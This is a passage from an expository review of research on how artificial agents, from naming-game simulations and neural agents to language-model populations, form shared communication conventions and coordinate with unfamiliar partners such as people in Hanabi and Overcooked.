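The population is certain to agree eventually. Baronchelli and colleagues consider a sequence in which one agent speaks twice to each of the others, always using the same word. The listener must have the word by the second time, so both agents delete all their other words. After these 2(N − 1) rounds, the whole population has only that word. This sequence is unlikely, but its probability is never below some positive number p, whatever the agents' lists contain. The chance that the agents still disagree after k stretches of this length is therefore at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches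 zero as k grows.

In simulations, agents agree much sooner than this argument suggests, though they seem to make little progress at first. Baronchelli and colleagues found that the early success rate after t rounds is about 3t/N², where N is the number of agents. With 1,000 agents, the success rate is only about 3% after 10,000 rounds, when the average agent has played 20 times. The agents collect more and more words until their lists overlap, and then they quickly settle on one word.

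The number of rounds needed for a population of N agents to agree grows as N^(3/2). A population 100 times as large needs 1,000 times as many rounds, or ten times as many per agent. Agents also need more memory, because the average word list at its longest grows as the square root of N, according to *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (2017). A coordinator could announce a word with one message per agent, so the extra communication needed without one grows with the population.

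Van Eecke, Beuls and colleagues (2022), in *Language games meet multi-agent reinforcement learning*, reformulated the naming game as a reinforcement learning problem. They argued that researchers in the two fields use very similar methods but miss each other's results because their terms and experimental designs differ. In their version, an agent observes the object and, when it is the listener, the word as well. It acts by saying a word or pointing to an object, and it is rewarded when the game succeeds. The rule for adding and deleting words is a decentralised learning algorithm.

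Unlike an independent Q-learner, an agent following the rule adds the words it hears to the same list it speaks from, so agents pick up each other's words by listening.

### Agents that sense differently

In the minimal game, both agents know which object the word is for. Robots have to work this out from sensor readings, which never exactly match from one robot to another. *A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* gives the example of two robots that record the same green toy as (7, 246, 9) and (5, 243, 2). An engineer could calibrate the cameras to match, but the guide rejects this because it requires a form of central control. Each robot instead forms its own colour categories and attaches words to them.

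Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions*, extended this approach to agents with many sensors. Ten agents played in pairs, with between three and ten objects in view, and the speaker had to direct the listener to one of them. For every word, an agent stores a typical value μ, a spread σ and a weight ω for each of its sensors. An object with sensor readings x then matches the word by

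Σ (ωᵢ / Σω) × exp(−|xᵢ − μᵢ| / σᵢ)

In a test with data on wines, one agent's word "zapose" came to depend only on residual sugar, with a center of μ = 0.137 and a spread of σ = 0.012, which corresponds to a medium-sweet wine. A wine at 0.137 gets a score of 1, a perfect match, and a wine at 0.161, which is 2σ above μ, scores 0.14.

The speaker considers only words that match the target better than any other object in view. It prefers those that do so by a wide margin and have worked well in past games, and if no word qualifies, it invents one. The listener points to the object that best matches the word, and the speaker confirms the choice or points to the right object. If the game succeeded, both agents raise the word's score, lower the scores of competing words, and adjust the stored values towards what they have just seen. If the listener pointed to the wrong object, both lower the word's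 score.

After a million games, agents succeeded more than 99.6% of the time on each of three datasets: computer-generated scenes, wines and credit card transactions. In 88% to 94% of games, the listener would have chosen the same word as the speaker. Botoko Ekila and colleagues then interfered with the 20 sensors the agents used for the scenes.

| Sensors | Success | Same word |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 working | 99.7% | 93.9% |
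| Large but constant calibration errors | 99.6% | 93.7% |
| Slight random noise | 98.4% | 82.7% |
| Heavy random noise | 87.0% | 46.6% |
| The same 10 sensors for every agent | 99.6% | 92.8% |
| A different random 10 for each agent | 85.6% | 59.0% |
| Each agent loses a random 10 halfway through | 90.0% | 66.6% |

Constant errors did no harm because each agent stores its own typical values. If a camera always makes things look too green, the agent's concepts are too green by the same amount. Two agents that each had ten random sensors shared only five on average, yet they understood each other in most games. Agents that lost ten sensors did somewhat better than agents that never had them, so the words they had agreed on earlier remained useful.

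The agents could also learn about new things without forgetting old ones. When they moved from scenes to wines, their success dropped to zero, then recovered as they invented new words. When they returned to the scenes, they succeeded as often as before.

When an agent in the simulation pointed at an object, the program showed its partner the right object, as the partner's own sensors perceived it. The partner therefore couldn't misread the gesture, which made this step easier than it would be for robots.

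### Neural agents that share only symbols

Botoko Ekila and colleagues hand-designed the rules that agents use to invent, adopt and adjust words. Toquebiau and colleagues replaced these rules with small neural networks that learn by gradients, and no gradients pass between agents.

In their game, the speaker sends one of 100 symbols to direct the listener to an object. Each agent has two networks, one that turns an object e into a vector f(e) and one that turns a symbol w into a vector g(w). The similarity between object and symbol is

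s(e, w) = f(e) · g(w) / √E

where E is the length of the vectors. The agent uses the same two networks for speaking and for listening.

As a speaker, it scores each symbol by how well it picks out the target from the other objects:

δ(w) = s(target, w) − log Σ exp s(other, w)

Suppose there are two other objects. Symbol 12 has a similarity of 3 to the target and of 2.9 and 0 to the others, so it scores 0.05. Symbol 40 has a similarity of 2 to the target and −1 to each of the others, so it scores 2.31. The speaker is far more likely to send symbol 40, although symbol 12 describes the target better. When Toquebiau and colleagues had speakers choose by similarity alone, success on photographs with ten objects in view fell from 97% to 10%, no better than guessing.

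The listener picks the object most similar to the symbol. Both agents then get a reward R of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and after a failure the listener is told the target. Each agent updates its own networks to reduce its own loss:

Speaker: −R log π_S(w)

Listener: −log p_L(target | w) − 0.2 log π_L(w)

The speaker becomes more likely to repeat a symbol that worked and does not change after a failure. The first term of the listener's loss trains it to understand the symbol. The second, the imitation term, makes the listener more likely to send that symbol when it next describes such a target.

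#### Success without a common language

Toquebiau and colleagues measured success and conventionality, which is the probability that two randomly chosen agents send the same symbol for the same target in the same scene. If seven of ten agents send one symbol and the other three send a different one, conventionality is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2)/(10 × 9), or 53%.

The table compares the model with two variants, one without the imitation term and one in which half of the agents always spoke and the other half always listened. It lists success first and then conventionality, both for ten agents after two million games.

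| Dataset | Alternating roles with imitation | Alternating roles only | Fixed roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour patches | 99.1%, 93.2% | 99.5%, 76.5% | 97.4%, 5.8% |
| Named objects in photographs | 99.6%, 94.1% | 99.1%, 53.8% | 97.9%, 1.6% |
| Celebrity faces | 97.4%, 82.7% | 98.6%, 68.4% | 88.5%, 13.8% |
| Everyday scenes | 96.5%, 81.9% | 97.9%, 66.5% | 82.6%, 10.1% |

In the fixed-role populations, learning was just as decentralised as in the others. On the colour patches, these agents succeeded in 97% of games, yet two speakers sent the same symbol only about 6% of the time. The listeners had learned several speakers' symbols as synonyms. No speaker heard another speaker, so nothing made their vocabularies converge. Decentralised learning alone therefore doesn't produce a common language, and a researcher can't tell from the success rate whether the agents share one.

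Speakers can differ like this because they have more symbols than they need. On the faces, conventionality in fixed-role populations was 81% with ten symbols, too few to do the task well, and fell to 6% with 500. Populations with alternating roles settled on 31 to 35 symbols whenever at least that many were available.

Alternating roles raised conventionality by 52 to 71 percentage points, and imitation added another 14 to 40. Imitation cannot replace alternation. In fixed-role populations on the faces, adding imitation raised conventionality only from 14% to 19%. Giving imitation five times the weight raised conventionality to 34%, but success fell to 77%.

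Alternation probably works so well here because each agent uses the same networks in both roles. An agent that learns to understand a symbol also becomes more likely to send it, much as an agent in the naming game adds a word it learns to the list it speaks from.

Two agents that take turns speaking and listening may still not develop a shared language. Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, tested this by having trained agents play the game with themselves. An agent from a population of two did no better than chance, because it spoke one language and understood another. In populations of three or more, agents understood themselves as well as they understood each other.

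Most neural experiments before 2022 used fixed roles and small populations. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2022) lists more than a dozen. Only the one by Graesser and colleagues let agents alternate between speaking and listening, and most used a single pair. Some of the oddities in the resulting languages may therefore come from these design choices, in which case they would have appeared even without central control.

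#### Larger populations and newcomers

Toquebiau and colleagues also trained populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents on the named objects, giving each agent about 100,000 games whatever the population size. Success fell slightly as the population grew, from 99.0% to 97.4% to 95.9%, while conventionality stayed between 91% and 92%. Graesser and colleagues also found that each agent needed no more games in larger populations, though their largest population had only ten agents. Neural agents may therefore avoid the increase in games per agent seen in the minimal naming game. This comparison is rough because the two kinds of experiment use different measures of agreement.

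Changing partners often helped agents agree on words. Neural networks usually learn from batches of examples, so a pair plays many games before either agent learns from them. When Toquebiau and colleagues trained agents this way, both success and conventionality fell as the batches grew.

A newcomer also learns to understand a common language faster. A new listener needed about 10,000 games to understand a population trained without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 when imitation had full weight. The newcomer was built like the other agents, so we can infer little from this result about people or systems with a different design.

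These agents had more in common than Botoko Ekila and colleagues' robots with different sensors. For each photographic dataset, a single pre-trained vision network turned the images into the same numbers for every agent. The experiments are therefore a weak test of agents that perceive the world differently, though they strongly test learning without shared internals.

### Language models and the question of prior knowledge

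Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play the naming game in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). Barrie and Törnberg reproduce the prompt in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025). The prompt describes a 100-round game with one other player, in which each player must pick a value, such as F or J. Both players gain 100 points if their values match and lose 50 if they don't. The prompt also includes the model's record of past rounds, but it doesn't mention that the partner keeps changing.

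Populations of several Llama models and of Claude 3.5 all reached agreement. They also showed collective bias, settling on some words more often than others even when individual models had no initial preference between them.

Barrie and Törnberg raised two objections. The first is that the program deletes an agent's other words after a success, as in the original naming game, so it is trivial that the agent then repeats the winning word. The second is that the models' training data may have included descriptions of such games, and the models may be reproducing known results. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to fourteen models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled. Most identified a coordination game and said that the best move after a success was to repeat the same choice. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

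In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli replied that the deletion rule explains agreement within a pair, while their study concerned agreement among many pairs that may start with different words. They asked models whether the game involved one opponent or a population, and every answer was one opponent. An agent that acted on this belief and stuck to its first successful word would prevent the population from agreeing.

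A minority of agents that always used a different word could overturn an established convention, although models that followed the known best strategy would have kept it. Some populations of Llama 3.1 also switched from a word they had agreed on to another without any such minority.

Later experiments weaken the first objection. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, kept the deletion rule but let a language model decide, as listener, whether to accept a word. Let π be the probability that it accepts a word already on its list, and φ the probability that it accepts one that isn't. In their simplified theory with two competing words, the population moves towards agreement if

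3π − 2φ − 1 > 0

A perfect listener has π = 1 and φ = 0, which gives 2. At the highest temperature, where a model's output is most random, a small Llama model had a π of about 0.55 and an initial φ of about 0.5. This gives −0.35, so its agents initially moved away from agreement. They agreed later, as the model accepted fewer unfamiliar words.

Even a positive value doesn't mean that agreement comes soon. At its lowest temperature, the model phi3 recognised about 75% of familiar words and accepted almost no unfamiliar ones, which gives a value of about 1.25. Its 150 agents collected more than 30 words each and had not agreed after 175,000 rounds. The deletion rule applied throughout, so the rule does not make agreement trivial.

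The second objection is harder to dismiss completely. A model's habit of repeating what has worked probably comes from its training, and may come partly from texts about coordination games. But this habit is a local rule, like the one that the designers of the original game wrote by hand, and knowing that players tend to agree doesn't tell an agent which word they will agree on. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that the experiments discovered anything new about such games, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the agents could agree without a coordinator.

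### How chance and bias choose the word

Agents with no preference can still end up agreeing because they speak in words. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, models each agent as a set of probabilities x, one for each possible name. The speaker picks a name y according to its probabilities, and the listener moves a fraction α of the way towards it:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αy

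Suppose each agent is equally likely to say "cat" or "dog", and α is 0.2. If a speaker says "cat", the listener's probability of saying "cat" rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The listener is then more likely to say "cat" to the next agent, so a random choice can spread through the population. Tanaka calls this memetic drift.

If the speaker sent its full probabilities instead, the listener would receive 0.5 and 0.5 and leave its own probabilities unchanged. A perfectly neutral population would therefore never form a convention. Letting agents see more of each other's internal states would remove the randomness that starts agreement.

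Reaching agreement by drift alone takes a number of exchanges that grows as N²/α², so doubling the number of agents quadruples the exchanges needed. Most models have at least a slight preference for one word, which has more effect in larger populations because chance events cancel out. When eight copies of GPT-4o chose between "cat" and "dog", the winner varied from run to run, but with 800 copies, "cat" won consistently.

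Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied this over a wide range of group sizes in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. For every possible memory of recent rounds, they recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words, then used these probabilities to simulate populations. They used word pairs likely to reveal bias, such as "her" and "his".

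Interaction could strengthen, create or reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. This threshold was two agents for one word pair with Llama and about 10,000 for another pair with Qwen. The winning word also depended on the model. Populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", and populations of GPT-4o and Llama on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences.

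#### Who talks to whom

In these simulations, any agent could meet any other. Real agents often have a few regular partners, so Passaro, Flint and colleagues placed 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents on networks in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026).

For three of the four models, agreement took longer when agents had fewer partners. Populations of 10,000 Qwen agents with four partners each took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as when any two agents could meet. With sixteen partners each, they took at most 1.8 times as long. But for one word pair, Llama populations reached agreement only in sparse networks.

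The network rarely affected which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. One exception was GPT-4o choosing between "she" and "he". In populations of 100,000, "she" won every run when any two agents could meet, but "he" won every run when each agent had four partners.

Networks also determine how easily a few agents can change a convention. Passaro and colleagues added agents that always used the losing word and never changed. To change the convention on the most uneven network, these agents typically had to make up 35% of the population if they had few partners, 16% if placed at random, and only 3% if they held the best-connected positions. Because they only repeat a word, such agents can steer a population without violating the autonomy condition.

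### One model, many agents

The populations of language models largely meet the autonomy condition when acting, since each agent chooses from its own record of past rounds. In some experiments a program deletes words from the agents' lists, but it uses only what happened in each agent's own exchange, so the agent could delete the words itself.

Because the agents are copies of one model, they meet the condition for learning only in what they pick up after training, and the experiments on group size make even this harder to judge. In a small group, different runs can end with different words, because the result depends a lot on chance and on which agents met. In a sufficiently large group, every run that reaches agreement ends with the same word. The agents still learn that word from each other, but the habits they all acquired in training largely determine it before the first round.

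When one word has an advantage among copies of a model, that advantage is an effect of centralised learning, even if the developer did not intend it. The developer could not have predicted it from the preferences of a single copy, because interaction can reverse them. In the minimal naming game, by contrast, no word has an advantage at any population size, so the convention always comes from the agents' history of interactions.

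Flint and colleagues, and Passaro and colleagues, built each population from a single model, so their results do not show what happens when a population mixes models. Qwen agents that tend towards "her" and Llama agents that tend towards "his" might agree on either word, or take much longer to agree. In language games, Botoko Ekila and colleagues varied the agents' sensors but gave them all the same rules for learning words, and Toquebiau and colleagues gave all their agents the same architecture and losses. These results show that agents can agree on words without a coordinator when they all learn in the same way, but separately built agents may learn differently.

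## Talking with people and with separately built systems

The agents in the previous section all learned in the same way and had many rounds to agree on words. An agent in practical use may have neither advantage, because it may have to work straight away with a person or with another company's system. In this section the partner always has the same goal as the agent, so the only obstacle is that the two did not learn together.

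Such meetings test the third premise of the argument for autonomy, that communication learned with central access fails, or cannot adapt, once that access is gone. Many centrally trained agents do fail with unfamiliar partners, but that alone doesn't support the premise, because agents trained without central access might fail just as badly.

### Meeting a partner for the first time

Most cooperative agents learn through self-play, in which one training program usually controls all the players and improves them together. Write J(π₁, π₂) for the average reward when the first player follows π₁ and the second follows π₂. To see how a team would do with strangers, researchers repeat the training from a different random start and swap players between the two teams. If the teams are A and B, their cross-play score, as Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*,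 define it, is

XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

A team with a high self-play score and a low cross-play score can play the game only with its own members. Cross-play costs far less than tests with people, and agents that cannot work with others trained separately by the same method are unlikely to work with anyone else.

Zero-shot coordination means working well with a new partner at the first meeting. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, introduced the problem using the example of self-driving cars from different firms meeting on the road. The firms may agree in advance on a training method, but not on what their cars will do. In ad hoc teamwork, however, the partner may have learned by any method. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, classify work with human partners as ad hoc teamwork.

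Hu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1 if both players choose the same one, and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine at random, so two players from separate training runs match about one time in nine and average 0.11. They would get 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever, though that lever is a worse choice for players who train together.

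Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, finds the tenth lever by scrambling the labels during training. In each episode the program relabels the game differently for each player, using only relabellings φ that leave the game itself unchanged. It then looks for the policy with the highest value of

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where the average is over all such relabellings. One player's lever 3 may be the other's lever 7, so a habit of pulling lever 3 earns very little. No relabelling can move the tenth lever, because its payoff is different.

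Other-Play is a clear case of central control during learning, because the training program controls both players and must be given the game's symmetries in advance. It is nevertheless meant to prepare agents for partners that the program does not control.

### Hanabi and the size of the gap

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to play the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to tell a partner, for example, which of their cards are blue or which are 3s. Good teams convey more than a hint's literal meaning, for example by agreeing that a certain hint means "play your newest card".

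Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random starts. One variant added a side task of predicting whether a card could be played or discarded.

| Training method | With its own partner | With a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the side task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play with the side task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

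The scores with familiar partners are almost the same, so they don't show how well the agents will play with strangers. In one pairing of self-play agents, the first hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and the other took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play prevents codes of this kind by shuffling the colours. It still allows codes in which a hint about any colour means "play your fifth card", because shuffling the colours doesn't change what the hint means.

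Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second, and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the first and 85% with the second. On the same decks, the Other-Play agent did better in fifteen of twenty cases and worse in three. People were harder partners for it than other Other-Play agents were, but a change in centralised training had made it much easier for people to play with than the self-play agent.

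#### One setting in the training program

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) later made a cleaner comparison in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. They trained Hanabi agents with independent PPO, a standard method, and varied the size of the bonus for acting unpredictably. After training, each agent took its policy's most probable action.

| Players | Small bonus: own team | Small bonus: strangers | Large bonus: own team | Large bonus: strangers |
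|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The two groups of four-player agents differed only in the size of the bonus, so central access cannot explain the jump from 0.31 to 24.10. A small game with three actions shows why the bonus works.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
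| **A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Against a partner that chooses at random, A and B earn 1/3 on average and C earns 1. In ordinary training, the partner soon happens to favour A or B, and the team reinforces that preference until both players always choose the same one and earn 2. Half of such teams settle on A and half on B, so players from separately trained teams average 0 when paired. A large enough bonus keeps the partner from favouring A or B, and C remains the best choice. Forkel and colleagues proved a general version for policies stored as a table and trained with exact gradients. They showed that, with a large enough bonus, training leads to the same joint policy from every starting point, and that this policy treats interchangeable options alike.

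The method can make agents miss the best plan, as happens in another of their games. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. The team gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or off at no loss, give up points to show Bob the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Strangers have no agreed meaning for the light, so their best plan is for Alice to show the animal. If this takes away 3 points, they earn 7, and training with a large bonus finds this plan. If it takes away 8, they would still earn 2, but Alice learns to end the game instead. The bonus stops her from inventing a code, but it also makes Bob act so randomly that she can't count on him to name an animal he has just seen. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the bonus made agents play as well with strangers as with their training partners only when it was so large that they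 hardly learned to play.

All these strangers were trained by nearly identical programs, whereas real developers would write their own. Wolski and colleagues imitated this by training Other-Play agents in Yokai with eleven versions of the program, which differed in network design, learning schedule and similar details. Agents scored 4.89 on average with strangers from the same version and 4.85 with strangers from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error. Developers would still have to agree on a training method, much as the players in repeated games needed compatible learning rules, but they wouldn't need access to each other's agents.

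### Human partners

An agent that avoids arbitrary conventions will do well with others that avoid them too, but people use them, and experienced Hanabi players have systems of them. Dizdarević and colleagues collected 101,096 two-player games from a website whose players follow a published set of conventions, and trained networks to imitate those players. These networks can stand in for people when testing any agent over a thousand games.

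| Agent | Average score with the stand-ins |
|---|---|
| The stand-ins themselves | 22.76 |
| Trained with an imitator of people, from all the games | 22.59 |
| Off-Belief Learning, without human games | 21.04 |
| Trained with an imitator of people, from 1,858 games | 19.41 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 |
| Self-play | 10.16 |

Off-Belief Learning trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random. From a hint about blue cards, the agent then learns which cards are blue but not why its partner gave the hint. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reported that agents trained this way did better than Other-Play agents when paired with a bot that copies human play. In three-player games, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with their own team, 17.36 with agents trained separately by the same method, and 12.18 with the bot.

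The two agents trained with an imitator differ in how much human play they could learn from. The agent that could learn from all the games did almost as well as the stand-ins, so it needed information about its future partners' habits. The scores are not comparable with those from the board game club, because here a team that made three mistakes scored zero, while Hu and colleagues let players keep their points. The stand-ins are also imitations of people, so good play with them may not fully carry over to real people.

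#### Kitchens

In the other standard test, two cooks share a small kitchen and try to deliver as many dishes as possible. Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019) based it on the video game Overcooked in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Their self-play agents did very well with each other. When paired with a model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that model. The pattern was the same but weaker with real people. The agents designed for human play gained mainly by adapting to what the person did.

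*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) found that such results arose mostly because agents met kitchen states they had never seen, and not because of clashing conventions, as researchers had believed for several years. Often the stranger had only moved a little differently or put a plate on an unusual counter, and the agent froze. In two of the five usual kitchens, agents did as well, or nearly as well, with strangers as with familiar partners. In the largest kitchen, they scored 163 with their own partners and 59 with strangers.

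Gessler and colleagues tested this explanation by collecting situations from games between the separately trained agents and starting later training episodes from them. Each agent still practised only with its own partner, so no common conventions could form. In the largest kitchen, the score with strangers rose to 140, and in a kitchen where the cooks work in separate areas it rose from 138 to 193. The method is more useful for explaining the failures than for fixing them, because the trainer needed access to all ten teams to gather these situations, and a developer preparing for unknown partners would not have that access.

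A more practical way to prepare an agent for unfamiliar situations is to train it in many different kitchens. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained a single policy to play both cooks in kitchens that a program generated at random, from a possible 1.16 × 10¹⁷. They then had 80 people cook with the agents in two kitchens that this policy had not trained in. With people, it scored higher than agents trained by ordinary self-play and agents that had practised in the test kitchen with a population of partners. Agents trained in the test kitchens with a method called E3T scored higher still. But people rated the policy trained across kitchens as more adaptive and less frustrating than the other agents, and it bumped into people least often.

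The policy practised only with itself, a form of parameter sharing, but it learned to keep out of other cooks' way, which helps in almost any kitchen. Both cooks could also see everything in these kitchens, so they had nothing to tell each other. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an earlier user study, reported a stronger result in one kitchen, where a method called CoMeDi exceeded the average score that participants reached with an expert human partner. Success in Overcooked is good evidence that an agent can share a workspace with people, but weaker evidence that it can communicate with them.

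### Private codes without central control

The results so far show that centrally trained agents can work with unfamiliar partners. Results from a game by Gessler and colleagues suggest that agents without central training do not manage this more reliably. If they did, the premise would still have some force.

Alice again sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. She presses one of several buttons, each of which controls two bulbs, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered. The animal determines which of the two lights up. Bob can always win by checking whether the lit bulb's number is odd or even, whichever button Alice presses. Ten pairs learned the game by independent Q-learning, a decentralised method. Every pair succeeded, but almost all failed when they swapped partners. If Alice always presses button 3, Bob learns what that button's two bulbs mean and nothing about the other bulbs.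 A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

The outcome depended on the range of signals that Bob had met, which decentralised learning didn't widen. Decentralised learning would not help in the lever game either, since two agents that learn from their own rewards have no more reason to prefer the tenth lever than centrally trained agents do. This agrees with the earlier result that central critics push policies, on average, in the same direction as separate critics.

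The gap can be wider still with human partners. Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, review how neural agents invent a language from nothing. Common words tend to be short in human languages, but early neural speakers used the longest messages they could, because longer messages are easier to tell apart. An alphabet of k symbols allows kⁿ messages of length n, so ten symbols give ten messages of length one and a thousand of length three. The reward did not favour short messages. Researchers recovered the human pattern by penalising long messages and making listeners guess early.

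Human languages are also compositional, so the meaning of "small cats" follows from the meanings of its parts. Galke and Raviv cite experiments in which people who learned a more compositional artificial language described new things in similar ways, even if they had never met. Neural agents developed such structure inconsistently. The most reliable remedy was to reset some agents' networks from time to time, so that the language had to be learnable for newcomers. A trainer could impose these pressures, but autonomous agents could also face them without a trainer if speaking took effort and newcomers kept arriving.

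The premise therefore does not always hold when agents first meet unfamiliar partners. Agents trained under central control can work with strangers if their training gave them a reason not to depend on private conventions, and learning without central control can still produce a code that nobody else understands.

#### Learning from the stranger

Results are worse for recovery, the main concern of Van Eecke and Beuls. Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens in which only one cook can see the recipe. In some, the cooks have no common signal at the start, but they learn after each delivery whether the dish was right. Two strangers could use that feedback to work out a code. For example, if an onion was on the middle counter before they delivered a correct onion soup, both might then treat an onion there as the order for onion soup.

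No method tested achieved this. In the simpler kitchen of this type, self-play teams scored 145 with their own partner and −81 with strangers, because teams lost points for wrong dishes. Other-Play teams scored 121 and −3. Agents trained with a population of partners scored 35 and 6.

These agents' weights were fixed by the time they met, so they could adapt only through what they remembered of the episode. The same would be true of an agent that learned alone and then stopped learning. To show that central training is at fault, an experiment would have to let centrally trained agents and agents that learned alone keep learning with the same outsider, then compare how fast they improve. None of these experiments does so. The results do support the narrower worry that training with partners whose communication code is already settled gives an agent no practice in working one out.

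### Language models and borrowed conventions

Language models pose the most serious objection to the third premise. Their training is centralised, yet they talk with people every day, and a model from one company can easily read a message from another company's model. The premise implies that they should struggle to communicate with anyone who had no part in their training.

They can do so because their training data already contained their future partners' conventions. Galke and Raviv attribute most of the similarities between language models and people to training on human data. The Hanabi agent with access to all the human games succeeded for a similar reason. So the objection to the premise stands, but the models' success depends on human writing having settled what a signal means, which gives them a convention in common with their partners. Without that, two models may be no better off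 than two separately trained lever-pulling agents.

#### Where human writing gives no answer

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with another version of the game with the cat and the dog. Here Alice can remove a wall at a cost of 5 to let Bob see the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. Signalling with the light costs nothing. If p is the chance that Bob reads the signal as Alice meant it and he always guesses, signalling earns

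10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

which exceeds 5 only if p is above 3/4. With no agreed meaning, p is 1/2 and the signal is worth nothing on average.

Hayler and colleagues told the models that they would play with independently developed partners. In one game, players used a light to signal whether they had seen a cat or a dog. Gemini 3 Pro noted that neither meaning of the light was better, then decided that "on" would usually stand for the cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, took the natural reading of "on" to be the dog. Several models turned the light on whichever animal they saw, so their signal carried no information. Across all pairings, average scores were well below the guaranteed 5.

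Telling the models that they were playing with an identical copy made their results worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and turned the light on for both animals in the rest. More capable models did not reliably do better. Two small models chose the safe option almost every time in the original game, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose it more often when they reasoned for longer.

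Some developers instead have a model write a program that will act for it. These programs often relied on the order of words. Some matched "cat" with "on" because each came first in its pair. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so they matched "cat" with "off". Even a common rule such as alphabetical order can fail across languages, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Katze* comes after *Hund* in German.

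Ordinary meanings could also help models coordinate. In a guessing game where the hints related sensibly to the answers, models that chose their own moves did as well as people and used the same strategies. The models therefore coordinated well when human usage suggested one answer, but poorly when it allowed several and they didn't notice.

The models did better when given a short written instruction to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, such as a signal that could equally well mean the opposite. With this instruction, they consistently removed the wall, and the failure rate fell in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2. Separate companies could adopt the same instruction without giving each other access to their models, much as they could agree on Other-Play.

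#### New conventions during a conversation

As a side effect of the instruction, the models kept to the safe option in games where the players could have built up a convention over several rounds, and never formed one. The earlier naming games show that language models can settle on a common word when they see their partner's choice in every round, but it is less clear that they do so unprompted in conversation. People who repeatedly describe the same picture to each other soon shorten "the one that looks like a dancer with raised arms" to "the dancer". Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, found that the models of the time could often follow a partner's shortened descriptions but did not shorten their own unless strongly prompted to.

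Beuls and Van Eecke (2024) point out in *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?* that children learn words through purposeful exchanges in surroundings that both parties perceive, whereas a language model learns mainly from how words are distributed in text. They trace several of the models' weaknesses to this way of learning, including the enormous amount of data they need and their trouble with human-like pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker intends). They propose agents that acquire language by taking part in the kind of exchanges children learn from.

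The failures with the light fit this diagnosis, since they come from poor judgements about what a partner will understand. They don't prove it, because the small models that chose the safe option also learned from text. The diagnosis also doesn't identify central control as the cause, since a developer could train a thousand agents on situated exchanges under one program, and an agent could read text on its own.

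#### Language drift

Agents that start with human language can also lose its conventions when they then train on task reward. This change in meaning or form is called language drift. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) studied it in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*. One agent translated French into English and a partner translated the English into German, with the reward depending only on the final German text. The intermediate English moved away from ordinary English because it only had to be useful to the partner. Requiring it to remain probable English kept the grammar intact, and tying it to pictures helped preserve the words' meanings.

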